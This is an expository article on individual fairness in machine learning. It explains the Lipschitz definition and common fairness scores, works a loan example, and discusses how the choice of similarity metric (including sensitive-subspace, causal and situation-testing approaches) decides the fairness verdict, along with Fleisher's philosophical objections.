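# How individual fairness depends on the similarity metric and on outliers

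## What individual fairness requires and how it is scored

Banks, universities and insurers base decisions on scores that statistical models give each applicant. Individual fairness requires such a system to treat similar people similarly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the same idea, in the maxim "treat like cases alike", to Plato's *Laws* and Aristotle's *Politics*, and describes it as still the dominant view of equality when Rousseau wrote about the subject in 1754.

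The maxim is incomplete because any two people are alike in some ways and different in others. Every claim of equality therefore raises the question "equal in what respect?", as another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy phrases it. The answer might be income and repayment history for a loan, but it would be something else for a place on a nursing course.

Much of the work on fair machine learning compares groups, and may require, for example, that a lender approve the same share of applicants from each ethnic group. But Zemel, Wu and colleagues pointed out in *Learning Fair Representations* (2013) that a firm can meet such a target while deliberately interviewing minority candidates it expects to fail. Individual fairness addresses this by comparing pairs of people.

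### The definition

The mathematical form in use today goes back to Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*. By their definition a decision system is fair if, for every two people $x$ and $y$,

$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x, y).$$

Here $M$ is the decision system, which assigns each person $x$ a set of chances $M(x)$, such as a 70% chance of approval and a 30% chance of refusal. $D$ measures how far apart two sets of chances are. The similarity metric, $d$, measures how far apart two people are for the task at hand. This distance caps how differently the system may treat them, so the system should treat people who are close together alike.

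This kind of bound is a Lipschitz condition. It usually has a constant $L$ in front of $d$, so the difference in treatment is at most $L$ times the distance. Dwork and colleagues omit the constant, which loses no generality as long as whoever supplies $d$ also sets its scale.

A common choice for $D$ is half the sum, over all outcomes, of the differences in probability. With only two outcomes, yes and no, this is the difference between two people's chances of a yes, and Rothblum and Yona (2018) use the condition in that form in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*. The philosopher Will Fleisher gives an example in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (2021). Two college applicants have similar grades and test scores and come from the same school, but one has a less wealthy family. The metric ignores wealth and puts them 0.01 apart. The model gives one a 0.9 chance of admission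 and the other 0.7. The difference in treatment is 0.2, twenty times what the condition allows.

It matters that the system gives each person a probability of a yes rather than a definite yes or no. If every answer were yes or no, the difference in treatment between two people would be either 0 or 1, and any two people less than 1 apart would need the same answer. Everyone in a long chain of applicants, each slightly different from the next, would then need the same decision. Probabilities can instead change gradually along the chain. A sharp cut-off doesn't allow this gradual change, and Fleisher cites work by Johnson and Jordan that criticizes a closely related principle because it would forbid such cut-offs, including a minimum driving age.

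A strict mathematical metric puts two things at distance zero only if they are the same thing. Dwork and colleagues drop that rule in a footnote, requiring only that $d$ is never negative, is the same in both directions, and puts everyone at distance zero from themselves. Two different people can therefore be at distance zero, which is useful when, for example, two loan applicants match in everything relevant and differ only in race. A metric that leaves race out puts them at distance zero, and the condition then requires identical chances for both. The footnote also drops the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, although some of the paper's proofs rely on it.

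A college that rejects every applicant treats them all the same, so it meets the condition under any similarity metric. Fleisher uses this case to argue that similar treatment is not enough for fairness. Dwork and colleagues knew that a rule that treats everyone the same always passes. They treat fairness as a constraint and choose, from the systems that meet it, the one that best achieves its user's goal.

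### Why the definition takes the distance as given

The inequality does not specify where $d$ comes from, and Dwork and colleagues left this open on purpose. They did not want to have to trust the party that classifies people, which they call the vendor. They expected that a regulator would typically impose the metric, or a civil rights organisation would propose it, and that it would be public and open to revision. The vendor could pursue its own goals as long as it met the constraint set by the metric. For example, one advertiser might look for people with good credit and another for people with poor credit, and both could satisfy the same metric. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) commends this division of labour because it separates legal and ethical argument from model training.

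Dwork and colleagues also thought that rough metrics were already in use, such as credit scores in lending or the mix of grades and test results at some colleges. Still, they called justifying the assumption that the metric is available one of the most challenging parts of their framework. Two years later, Zemel and colleagues, a team that included three of the five original authors, wrote that the approach to some extent turns the problem of fair classification into one of finding a fair distance metric.

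### Three families of fairness score

A model fails the definition if it breaks the condition for even one pair in a million. Auditors usually want to know how badly a model fails, so they compute a fairness score, which measures how far the model meets individual fairness on a particular dataset. Three families of score are common, and *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* (2025), an audit of how anonymising data affects fairness, uses a version of each. In the formulas below, $f(x_i)$ is the model's prediction for person $i$, a number between 0 and 1, and $n$ is the number of people.

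One family starts from the Lipschitz ratio of a pair, which is the difference in their treatment divided by the distance between them. The fairness score is the largest ratio in the dataset:

$$\max_{i \ne j} \frac{|f(x_i) - f(x_j)|}{d(x_i, x_j)}$$

The maximum ratio of prediction distance to distance between individuals is the smallest constant $L$ for which the Lipschitz condition holds on the data, so lower is better. It is infinite if two people at distance zero receive different predictions. Because a single pair determines the maximum, Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2026), in *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, use the 99th percentile of the ratios instead, for a more stable score. The maximum has the advantage of identifying a specific pair. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025), in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, argue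 that any failure of individual fairness should produce finite evidence, and such a pair, with its two predictions, is evidence of that kind.

The consistency score, from Zemel and colleagues, compares each person with the $k$ people nearest to them. It is one minus the average gap between a person's prediction and the mean prediction of those neighbours:

$$1 - \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} |f(x_i) - m_i|, \qquad m_i = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j \in N_k(i)} f(x_j)$$

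$N_k(i)$ is the set of neighbours of person $i$, and $m_i$ is their mean prediction. A higher score is better, and 1 is perfect. Distance is used only to choose the neighbours, so a chosen neighbour at distance 1 counts the same as one at distance 100. The score is popular because it requires little from the auditor. Maity (2026) notes in *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* that metrics made for a specific task are rarely available, and that auditors commonly use nearest neighbours among the recorded features instead.

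Published versions of the formula differ. The 2013 paper printed it with $1/k$ outside the absolute value, which compares each prediction with the sum of the neighbours' predictions instead of their mean. With five neighbours, a model that gave everyone 0.5 would then score 0.6 instead of 1. *iFair* (2018), a paper on learning fair representations of data, corrected what it called a minor bug, but its version averages the gaps to the individual neighbours, which is a stricter test. For example, a prediction of 0.5 equals the mean of two neighbours at 0 and 1, but its average gap to them is 0.5. Earlier documentation for AIF360, an open-source library of fairness tools, reproduced the 2013 formula. The current documentation has the version shown above, with five neighbours as the default. All of these versions agree when there is only one neighbour.

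The graph score treats people as points in a network, the similarity graph, and joins those who are comparable. Each pair has a similarity $S_{ij}$, which is zero if the two are not joined, and the score adds up similarity times squared difference in prediction:

$$\sum_{i<j} S_{ij} \, (f(x_i) - f(x_j))^2$$

A lower score is better. In *FairExpand* (2025), Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues credit Kang and colleagues with the first framework for individual fairness on graphs, InFoRM, and adapt its measure. Their version counts each pair twice, which only doubles the score. The survey *Fairness in Graph Mining* (2022) writes the score in matrix notation as $\mathrm{Tr}(\hat{Y}^\top L_S \hat{Y})$, where $\hat{Y}$ holds the predictions and $L_S$, the graph's Laplacian, is a matrix built from the similarities.

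The similarities can come from human judgements, with 1 for pairs who should be treated alike and 0 otherwise, or from a metric. Petersen, Yurochkin and colleagues (2021), in *Post-processing for Individual Fairness*, set $S_{ij} = \exp(-\theta \, d(x_i, x_j)^2)$ when the distance is at most a threshold $\tau$, and zero beyond it. Here $\theta$ controls how fast similarity fades with distance. They cut off distant pairs because the original condition restricts the outputs for dissimilar people as well as similar ones, and adjusting a model's outputs to satisfy it for every pair hurt the model's performance.

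A model that gives everyone the same prediction gets a perfect result on all three, just as the college that rejects everyone satisfies the definition. So a fairness score is informative only alongside a measure of accuracy.

### Three loan applicants

Suppose a lender's model predicts, for each applicant, a probability of approval. The lender records two features.

| Applicant | Income | Years at address | Prediction (score) |
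|---|---|---|---|
| A | £30,000 | 2 | 0.30 |
| B | £31,000 | 10 | 0.70 |
| C | £38,000 | 2 | 0.35 |

The ordinary straight-line distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each feature. With income in thousands of pounds, A and B differ by 1 in income and by 8 in years, so they are $\sqrt{1 + 64} = 8.06$ apart. A and C differ only in income, by 8, so they are 8 apart. B and C differ by 7 in income and by 8 in years, so they are $\sqrt{49 + 64} = 10.63$ apart.

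| Pair | Distance | Difference in prediction | Lipschitz ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 8.06 | 0.40 | 0.0496 |
| A–C | 8.00 | 0.05 | 0.0063 |
| B–C | 10.63 | 0.35 | 0.0329 |

The largest Lipschitz ratio is 0.0496, from A and B. The model just passes with $L = 0.05$, which lets their probabilities differ by up to 0.403, but fails with $L = 0.04$, which lowers the limit to 0.322. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues count a model as fair if its ratio is at most 1, but with these distances that rule would pass any model, since two probabilities never differ by more than 1 and the closest pair is 8 apart. The scale of the metric has to suit the scale of the treatment. Dwork and colleagues likewise say that plain differences in probability call for a metric that puts very dissimilar people close to 1 apart.

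The consistency score with one neighbour compares each individual's prediction with that of their nearest neighbour. A's nearest neighbour is C, at a distance of 8.00, compared with 8.06 for B. A is the nearest neighbour of both B and C. The gaps in prediction are 0.05 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.05 for C. They average 0.167, so the consistency score is 1 − 0.167 = 0.833.

The simplest way to assign the similarities that the graph score needs is to join people no more than 9 apart and give each joined pair a similarity of 1. This joins A to B and A to C, so the score is $0.40^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.1625$. Nearly all of it comes from the gap between A and B, which is eight times the gap between A and C and so contributes 64 times as much when squared.

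None of the three numbers shows whether A's prediction is too low or B's is too high. These scores lack the direction that Ben-David and colleagues want notions of individual fairness to have, for instance by ranking the possible decisions from worse to better.

The calculation also uses straight-line distance on these two columns, a choice that nobody has defended. It makes one year at an address worth £1,000 of income, and recording income in pounds instead of thousands would change who is nearest to whom. Even with the distance fixed, C is A's nearest neighbour by a margin of only 0.06. If C earned £100 more and every prediction stayed the same, A's nearest neighbour would be B and the consistency score would drop to 0.717. Maity proves that a person's neighbours cannot change as long as this margin is more than four times the largest error in anyone's recorded position. For A, that guarantee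 covers income errors of up to about £15.

Individual fairness requires deciding which distance to use and who has the right to choose it. Even after everyone agrees on a distance, somebody has to decide what similar treatment means for people who are far from everyone else. If an applicant is far from all the others, the consistency score still assigns that person a nearest neighbour, while the graph score leaves them out.

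## What can count as similarity between people

In the loan example, a difference of one year at an address counted as much as a difference of £1,000 in income only because of the units the lender used to record them. Every similarity metric sets how much a difference in one attribute counts relative to a difference in another. General-purpose distances set this by a fixed formula, whatever the decision is about. Metrics designed for fairness are based on a view about which differences should not count.

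### Distances between recorded features

The usual remedy for mismatched units is to standardise each feature, which means dividing it by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely people in the data vary on it. Let $x_j$ and $y_j$ be two people's standardised values for feature $j$. The Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance from the loan example. The Manhattan distance adds up the differences feature by feature, like a walk along the blocks of a city grid:

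$$d_{\text{Euc}}(x, y) = \sqrt{\sum_j (x_j - y_j)^2}, \qquad d_{\text{Man}}(x, y) = \sum_j |x_j - y_j|$$

Suppose the standard deviation is £10,000 for income and 4 years for time at an address. Applicants A and B, who are £1,000 and 8 years apart, now differ by 0.1 and 2 standard deviations, so their Euclidean distance is 2.00. A and C, who differ only by £8,000, are 0.8 apart. C was already A's nearest neighbour by a very small margin, and the margin is now large.

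The two formulas can also give different answers about who is closer to A. Someone who differs from A by 0.8 on both features is 1.13 away by the Euclidean formula and 1.6 away by the Manhattan formula. Someone who differs by 1.3 on income alone is 1.3 away by both. The first person is closer by the Euclidean formula and the second by the Manhattan formula, because the Euclidean formula squares the differences, which makes one large difference count for more than two moderate ones.

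Both distances are appropriate only if every recorded feature is relevant and a difference of one standard deviation matters equally for every feature. They also depend on who else is in the data. The same two applicants are further apart at a bank whose customers all earn similar amounts than at a bank whose customers' incomes vary widely.

Features often overlap, as income and savings do, and the formulas above then count much the same difference twice. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this with the covariance matrix $S$, which records how the features vary together:

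$$d_{\text{Mah}}(x, y) = \sqrt{(x - y)^\top S^{-1} (x - y)}$$

Suppose standardised income and account balance have a correlation of 0.8. If one applicant is a standard deviation above another on both, the Euclidean distance between them is 1.41 and the Mahalanobis distance is 1.05. If the applicant is a standard deviation above on income but a standard deviation below on balance, the Euclidean distance is still 1.41, but the Mahalanobis distance is 3.16, because higher incomes usually go with higher balances. The Mahalanobis formula therefore counts a rare kind of difference as a large one. That is useful for spotting unusual records but strange as a principle of fairness, because a person with an unusual combination of features ends up far from most other people, and the Lipschitz condition then protects that person less.

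None of these formulas can handle categories such as marital status without a further decision. The simplest option is the Hamming distance, which counts the features on which two people differ. If two applicants have the same occupation and marital status but one rents and the other owns a home, their Hamming distance is 1, or 1/3 as a share of the three features. Small, Sokol and colleagues (2024), in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, ask how different a married person is from an unmarried one, all else being equal. When the data has many features, this one difference makes little difference to the overall comparison. But when predicting whether someone has children, it matters a lot, however many other features there are.

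Gower's distance handles numbers and categories together by averaging a separate distance for each of the $p$ features:

$$d_{\text{Gow}}(x, y) = \frac{1}{p} \sum_{j=1}^{p} \delta_j, \qquad \delta_j = \begin{cases} |x_j - y_j| \,/\, (\max_j - \min_j) & \text{for numbers} \\ 0 \text{ if equal, } 1 \text{ if not} & \text{for categories} \end{cases}$$

Here $\max_j$ and $\min_j$ are the highest and lowest values of feature $j$ in the data. Suppose incomes run from £20,000 to £120,000 and years at an address from 0 to 40, and that A and B rent while C owns. Then A and B are (0.01 + 0.20 + 0)/3 = 0.07 apart, and A and C are (0.08 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.36 apart, so A's nearest neighbour is now B. The formula gives the difference between renting and owning the same weight as the difference between the lowest and highest incomes, which few lenders would explicitly defend.

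In networks, people may have connections as well as features. The Jaccard similarity of two people is the number of contacts they share divided by the number of contacts that either has:

$$J(x, y) = \frac{|N(x) \cap N(y)|}{|N(x) \cup N(y)|}$$

$N(x)$ is the set of $x$'s contacts. If one person knows P, Q and R and another knows Q, R, S and T, they share two contacts out of five, so their similarity is 0.4. Cosine similarity compares two lists of numbers by the angle between them:

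$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{\sum_j x_j y_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j x_j^2} \, \sqrt{\sum_j y_j^2}}$$

Subtracting the cosine or Jaccard similarity from 1 gives a distance. Cosine similarity ignores overall size, so someone who earns £20,000 and owes £10,000 has a similarity of exactly 1 with someone who earns £200,000 and owes £100,000. That suits a task where only proportions matter, such as comparing tastes in films, but a lender would probably want to tell these two people apart. Using the Jaccard similarity of people's contacts assumes that people with the same contacts deserve the same treatment, which is doubtful wherever people mix mainly within their own ethnic group or class.

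These distances are popular because they need no knowledge of the task. Small and colleagues assume they cannot see the model's inputs, so they use Euclidean, Hamming and Gower distances. They note that tailor-made distances make results hard to compare between experiments and dependent on how good the tailoring is. But a generic distance also has to suit the task, and nobody has checked whether it does. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026), a paper on fairness in predicting when events such as deaths will happen, states that humans need to define similarity in context, beyond simply subtracting one person's attributes from another's. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues likewise call for deep knowledge of the use case. They add that a similarity graph built with Mahalanobis distances might improve a consistency score computed with Euclidean ones, so they keep the distance fixed when they compare methods.

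### Removing the protected attribute and its traces

The most obvious way to build fairness into a metric is to compute the distance on every feature except the protected attribute.

Leaving out a sensitive attribute doesn't hide it when other features carry the same information. Dwork and colleagues call such features redundant encodings, and cite a study of Facebook users that used the stated preferences of a man's male friends to predict whether he was interested in men. Deleting his own entry would hardly have hidden it. An older example is redlining, the practice of denying financial services to neighbourhoods because their residents are poor or people of color. Iritie and Lenders (2024), in *From Laws to Algorithms*, make the same point about postal codes. They argue that postal codes may correlate with loan decisions but can't justify unfair ones, because historical racism in housing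 ties postal codes to ethnicity.

Suppose a lender drops race and uses Gower's distance on income, housing and postcode. Two applicants with the same income and housing but different postcodes are 1/3 apart, so the fairness condition lets their chances of approval differ by up to 33 percentage points. If the postcodes are segregated by race, the lender can treat applicants of different races very differently and still satisfy the condition.

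One way to handle a proxy such as postcode is to give it a weight of zero, or close to it. Iritie and Lenders use a weighted version of Gower's distance for this purpose, with weights learned from data. But many proxies are also relevant to the decision. Income, for example, correlates with gender in most countries, but a lender can't reasonably ignore it.

Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), in *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, therefore remove part of the information in a feature instead of the whole feature. They treat each person as a point in space, with one axis per feature, and look for the sensitive directions, the directions of movement that go with a change in the protected attribute. Their distance ignores movement along these directions and measures what is left:

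$$d(x, y) = \sqrt{(x - y)^\top \Sigma \, (x - y)}$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ is a projection that sets the sensitive directions to zero. If there is one sensitive direction $w$ of length 1, the squared distance is the ordinary squared distance minus $(w \cdot (x - y))^2$. Suppose the features are standardised income and weekly hours, and the direction that best predicts gender is $w = (0.6, 0.8)$. Two people who differ by 0.6 in income and 0.8 in hours are at distance zero, because their difference is entirely along $w$. Two people who differ by 1 in hours alone are $\sqrt{1 - 0.64} = 0.6$ apart.

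Yurochkin and colleagues tried this on Adult, a dataset of about 45,000 people used to predict who earns at least $50,000. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, to predict gender from the other features. They treated the direction it found, along with the gender and race columns, as the sensitive directions. They then trained a classifier to perform well even when a person's record is changed in the worst way possible within a small distance under this metric.

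To test the result, they made two copies of every record that differed only in whether the person was a husband or a wife. An ordinary neural network classified both copies the same way in 84.8% of cases, and the new classifier did so in 93.4%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for high and low earners, was 82.9% for the ordinary network and 78.9% for the new classifier. When they instead deleted the sensitive directions from the data and trained as usual, they lost almost no accuracy, but agreement rose only to 86.8%. Much of the improvement in agreement therefore came from how they used the metric in training.

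The choice of directions also matters. In a second experiment, Yurochkin and colleagues trained a model to rate words as positive or negative and wanted it to rate all personal names alike. The ordinary model rated names typical of white Americans 7.01 points higher on its internal scale than names typical of African Americans. Removing the directions given by the 94 test names cut this gap to 0.11, and removing 50 directions drawn from a list of New York baby names cut it to 0.30. They also compared "Let's go get Italian food" with "Let's go get Mexican food", which contain no names. The ordinary model rated these 4.10 points apart. The baby-name metric reduced this gap to 0.23, but the metric built from the test names reduced it only to 1.11. Yurochkin and colleagues warn that expert knowledge can be too specific to carry over to new cases.

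A single fitted direction may not capture every trace of gender in the other columns. The projection also discards everything along that direction, including differences that a lender might legitimately consider. Fleisher also objects on moral grounds that affirmative action cannot count as fair under a metric that requires the same result regardless of a person's race, and that such a metric therefore abandons the "awareness" in the title of Dwork and colleagues' paper.

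### Distance in qualification

A different approach compares people only on how well qualified they are. If $q(x)$ is an estimate of how likely $x$ is to repay a loan or finish a degree, the distance is

$$d(x, y) = |q(x) - q(y)|.$$

If similarity is measured by the chance of repaying a loan, applicants with chances of 0.92 and 0.90 are 0.02 apart, however different their lives are. Dwork and colleagues remarked that a one-dimensional metric like this, such as a credit score, looks more like a measure of quality than of similarity.

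This distance can be applied to the loan data of Small and colleagues. They examined a decision rule that equalises error rates between racial groups partly by lottery, with the same odds for everyone in a group whose credit score falls between two thresholds. Under this rule, a white applicant with a score of 25 has a 50% chance of a loan and one with a score of 24.5 has none, although the second is only 1.03 times as likely to default. This breaks individual fairness. A white applicant with a score of 49.5 also has a 50% chance, although the applicant at 25 is 6.6 times as likely to default. This doesn't break individual fairness, because the condition never requires different treatment for different people.

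This distance does not require a separate decision about how much income, age and postcode count relative to one another, because the prediction model already determines that. Using it assumes that the model's weighting is fair. If a bank's past decisions or a hostile workplace lowered one group's success rate, $q$ will be lower for that group, and the metric will treat the result of past unfairness as a difference in merit.

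### Situation testing and causal distance

Courts face the same problem in discrimination cases, because they need to know how the decision-maker would have treated a comparable person from another group. Situation testing is a legal method that compares pairs of people who are alike except for the protected attribute. Data mining researchers later adapted it to make such comparisons across a whole dataset of decisions.

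Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, describe how it works. For each complainant, say a woman who applied for a loan, the method finds the $k$ women nearest to her and the $k$ men nearest to her. It measures nearness with Gower's distance and leaves gender out. It then subtracts the share of the men who were refused, $p_m$, from the share of the women who were refused, $p_w$:

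$$\Delta p = p_w - p_m$$

A positive difference is a sign of possible discrimination. Suppose each group has 30 people and the bank refused 18 women and 9 men. Then $\Delta p = 0.6 - 0.3 = 0.3$. To allow for chance, Alvarez and Ruggieri subtract a margin of $1.645\sqrt{(p_w(1-p_w) + p_m(1-p_m))/k}$, which is 0.20 here. This leaves 0.10, which is above zero, so the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level. A court would still have to hear the bank's justification.

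Situation testing is narrower than the Lipschitz condition. If a bank treats two similar women very differently, that alone does not count as discrimination, because the test detects only patterns that follow the protected attribute. The method also depends on the neighbours being similar. Iritie and Lenders point out that the $k$ nearest people may still be far away, so they exclude anyone beyond a maximum distance. They also require counting refusals in both groups, because an earlier version measured only how often the favoured neighbours succeeded and could find discrimination where both groups did equally well.

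Critics cited by Alvarez and Ruggieri, among them the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann, argue that situation testing can treat people as similar when they are not. It compares a woman with men on the same salary, but if discrimination has lowered her salary, she needed more effort than those men to reach the same figure.

A causal metric is meant to correct for this. It requires a structural causal model, a set of equations that describe how the protected attribute affects the other features and how these affect one another. The analyst first uses a woman's record, $x$, to infer the part of her salary that the equations don't explain. The analyst then changes her gender in the model and recalculates everything that depends on it, keeping the unexplained part fixed. The result is her counterfactual, $x^{\text{CF}}$, a man who differs from her only in the ways the model attributes to gender.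 Her distance from an actual man $y$ is then $d(x^{\text{CF}}, y)$ instead of $d(x, y)$. If being a woman lowers salary by 15,000 dollars a year in the model, a woman earning 35,000 dollars is at distance zero from an otherwise identical man earning 50,000. In Alvarez and Ruggieri's example, a woman with a salary of 35,000 dollars becomes a man with a salary of 50,796 dollars and a larger account balance.

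Causal situation testing flagged far more women than ordinary situation testing did on artificial data with 5,000 loan applicants, 1,712 of them women. The data had a penalty for women built into both salaries and balances. With groups of 30, the ordinary version flagged 65 women and the causal version flagged 313. With groups of 15, the ordinary version flagged 55 women, and the causal version flagged those 55 and 233 others.

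In the cases that only the causal version found, the bank had refused on average 92% of the women nearest to the complainant and 99% of the men with similar finances. Judged by their recorded finances, these women had no grievance. But the bank had refused only 5% of the men nearest to the women's counterfactuals. The two methods compare the women with different men, and the bank's decisions cannot show which comparison is right.

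Alvarez and Ruggieri knew the true equations because they generated the data, but no real lender knows the equations behind its data. They say that the causal model of a real dataset has no ground truth, and that it describes an agreed view of the problem, which may not be the only or the correct one. They also assume that no hidden factor influences several features at once, and call this assumption "particularly deceitful" because it is hard to test. Someone who thinks women's lower salaries reflect free choices would write different equations and find fewer cases.

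### Recorded features and the qualities they stand for

The dispute over salaries is one case of a more general problem. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, separate the qualities on which a decision-maker would like to base a decision from the features that anyone can record. They call the first the construct space and the second the observed space. Their examples include these:

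| What the decision-maker wants to predict | Underlying quality | Recorded feature |
|---|---|---|
| Performance in college | Intelligence | IQ |
| Performance in college | Success in high school | Grade average |
| Reoffending | Propensity to commit crime | Family history of crime |
| Reoffending | Aversion to risk | Age |
| Productivity at work | Knowledge of the job | Years of experience |

*The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) adds another example, pairing frugality with the ratio of debt to credit. *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) contrasts the grade a student received with the one the student should have received without discrimination.

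Individual fairness is about people who really are similar, but an auditor can only compute distances between records. Friedler and colleagues show when this is good enough. Write $d_{\text{true}}$ for the distance between two people's underlying qualities and $d_{\text{rec}}$ for the distance between their records, and suppose the two never differ by more than $\epsilon$. If a model satisfies the condition on the records, the difference in treatment $D$ obeys

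$$D \le d_{\text{rec}} \le d_{\text{true}} + \epsilon.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$, two people who are truly 0.02 apart can differ by at most 0.03 in treatment. Friedler and colleagues call the assumption that $\epsilon$ is small "what you see is what you get". They show that without it, nobody can guarantee fairness.

Random error in the records weakens the fairness guarantee for everyone. Friedler and colleagues worry more about structural bias, where recording distorts the distances between groups more than the distances within them. They cite research that verbal questions in the SAT, the American college admissions test, work differently for African-American students. A Black student and a white student of equal ability may then have very different scores, and a college can treat them differently without violating a fairness condition that measures similarity by SAT scores.

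People who suspect structural bias often assume instead that all groups have nearly the same spread of underlying ability, which Friedler and colleagues call "we're all equal". They then treat gaps between groups in the records as measurement errors. Both assumptions are about qualities that nobody can observe, so the records alone aren't enough to determine which is right.

The admissions office also has to decide which qualities it cares about. Friedler and colleagues imagine one office that wants students who have already achieved a lot when they apply, another that wants innate potential regardless of upbringing, and a third that wants admissions to even out class differences. A student from a poor school may be similar to another applicant by one office's standard and dissimilar by another's, even if all three offices have perfect information.

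### Fleisher's two objections

Fleisher argues that such choices undermine individual fairness as a definition of fairness. The argument from prior moral judgements runs as follows:

1. Nobody can apply the definition without a similarity metric, and the metric has to reflect the differences that are relevant to the task.
2. Which differences are relevant, and how much each should count, depends on what it is fair to take into account.
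3. The idea of similarity doesn't settle what it is fair to take into account.
4. So whoever builds the metric must already have judged what is fair, and the definition cannot supply that judgement.

Two cases support the third premise. In the first, a university trains a model on past admissions decisions that favoured white applicants. The model learns the same preference, and its predictions of success are accurate because racism on campus and in the job market holds Black students back. In the second, a university adds points to Black applicants' SAT scores because the test may be biased and these students typically have less access to test preparation. Its model learns to admit more of them. Each university could define a metric under which its model treats similar people similarly, and both metrics would take race into account. Under the second university's metric, a white applicant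 with 1400 is close to a Black applicant with 1250. Fleisher considers the first practice unfair and the second fair, or at least less unfair, but the formula does not distinguish between them.

The first case also shows that we can't avoid the problem by using a factual measure, distance in predicted success, because the metric is objectionable there even though the prediction is accurate. Fleisher notes that philosophers have long called the maxim of treating like cases alike empty for the same reason. The argument doesn't show that the maxim is false, and Fleisher doesn't claim that it does.

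The second objection is that some metrics cannot exist. Bridget and Claire apply to a university that values academic success, intellectual achievement, community and diversity. Both have a grade average of 3.8 and an SAT score of 1300. Bridget has volunteered for charity, and Claire has won science competitions. The committee can't decide between them. Claire then retakes the test and scores 1320, which makes her application slightly better, but the committee is still undecided. Fleisher finds this indecision reasonable and takes it as a sign that the values are incommensurable, meaning no common measure allows a straightforward trade of one for another.

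Now add Alice, the ideal student, and measure everyone's distance from her. Write $C$ for Claire before the retake and $C^+$ for Claire after it. In Fleisher's account, the committee's judgements require

$$d(A, B) = d(A, C), \qquad d(A, B) = d(A, C^+), \qquad d(A, C^+) < d(A, C).$$

The two equalities imply $d(A, C^+) = d(A, C)$. This contradicts the inequality, so no set of numbers can represent what the committee thinks.

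The argument is weakest in its step from "undecided" to "equally distant". The committee might be undecided because the two candidates are too close to call, which would fit distances of 0.300 for Bridget, 0.305 for Claire and 0.295 for Claire after the retake. Fleisher would answer that the committee already has all the facts and is undecided because of the values themselves. But the Lipschitz condition only sets an upper limit on differences in treatment, and an error of 0.005 in a distance moves that limit by 0.005. How much the objection matters in practice depends on how large an improvement in Claire's score would still leave the committee undecided. An approximate metric loses little if 20 points make no difference but 50 would, whereas any single number for the distance is largely arbitrary if the committee would still hesitate after 200 points.

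Fleisher considers replacing distances with a partial ranking of who is more similar to whom. This avoids putting a number on every difference, but it constrains decisions less, because a ranking doesn't measure how large the differences are. The ranking would also have to treat Bridget and both versions of Claire as tied, although Claire's second application is plainly better than her first.

### Whether publishing the metric answers the objections

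Defenders of individual fairness can accept that the metric contains a moral judgement and argue that it is useful for that reason. Dwork and colleagues urge institutions to publish the metrics they already use. An admissions office that adds 150 points to some applicants' scores has made a moral judgement, whether or not it says so. If it publishes the metric, applicants can object to the 150 points, and a regulator can check whether the model applies them.

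Fleisher accepts part of this argument. Once people have made their judgements about fairness, a metric can collect them, and the Lipschitz condition can help find decisions that violate them. Fleisher argues that this supports individual fairness as a tool but not as a definition of fairness, and only for tasks where a coherent metric exists. That seems right, and defenders of individual fairness lose little by accepting it, since a regulator needs a tool more than a definition.

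The reply depends on people being able to understand what they are asked to contest. A weighted Gower distance is easy to understand. Anyone can read that postcode has a weight of zero and that renting counts for as much as £100,000 of income, and can say what is wrong with it. Causal equations are harder, but Alvarez and Ruggieri see them as a place for stakeholders and experts to contribute, and people can dispute a claim such as "being a woman costs 15,000 dollars a year". A Mahalanobis distance on 50 features has 1,275 separate entries in its matrix, and few applicants could find the one that hurts them. Sensitive directions in a model of language, where each word is a list of 300 numbers, present the same difficulty, as do metrics learned from human judgements. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (Olson, Deng and colleagues, 2026), for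 example, fits a Mahalanobis distance to answers about which of two people is more like a third.

It also matters who makes the choice. Iritie and Lenders warn that if developers pick the fairness definition, they gain power without justification from the regulators and judges who are meant to check their systems. This can happen without bad intent. An auditor who standardises the columns and looks up the nearest neighbours has decided that a standard deviation of income matters as much as a standard deviation of age, and may not have noticed that this decision is open to dispute.

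## Why the fairness verdict follows the metric

For every pair of people, the Lipschitz condition compares the difference in how the model treats them with the distance between them under the metric. An auditor can therefore change the verdict by changing the metric, even if the model stays the same.

### Larger distances permit more

Suppose that one metric, $d$, is never smaller than another, $d'$, for any pair of people. Then every model that is fair under $d'$ is also fair under $d$, because

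$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d'(x, y) \le d(x, y).$$

In *Individual Fairness Revisited*, Yeom and Fredrikson (2020) give this argument and describe metrics as upper bounds on how much a model's outputs can vary. If a metric puts everyone at distance zero, only a model that treats everyone the same can pass. Any model passes when the metric puts everyone at least 1 apart, because two people's chances of approval never differ by more than 1.

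Adding features can change how differently a model may treat two people. The Manhattan and Euclidean distances add a term for each feature, and the term is never negative, so recording more features can increase the distance between two people but never reduce it. If features run from 0 to 1, two applicants who differ by 0.05 on each of 20 features are at a Manhattan distance of 1, and the lender may approve one for certain and refuse the other for certain. Gower's distance is an average, so adding features can also reduce it. In the loan example, A and C were 0.36 apart on three features. If the lender adds three more features on which they agree, the distance falls to 0.18, and the permitted difference in their treatment also halves.

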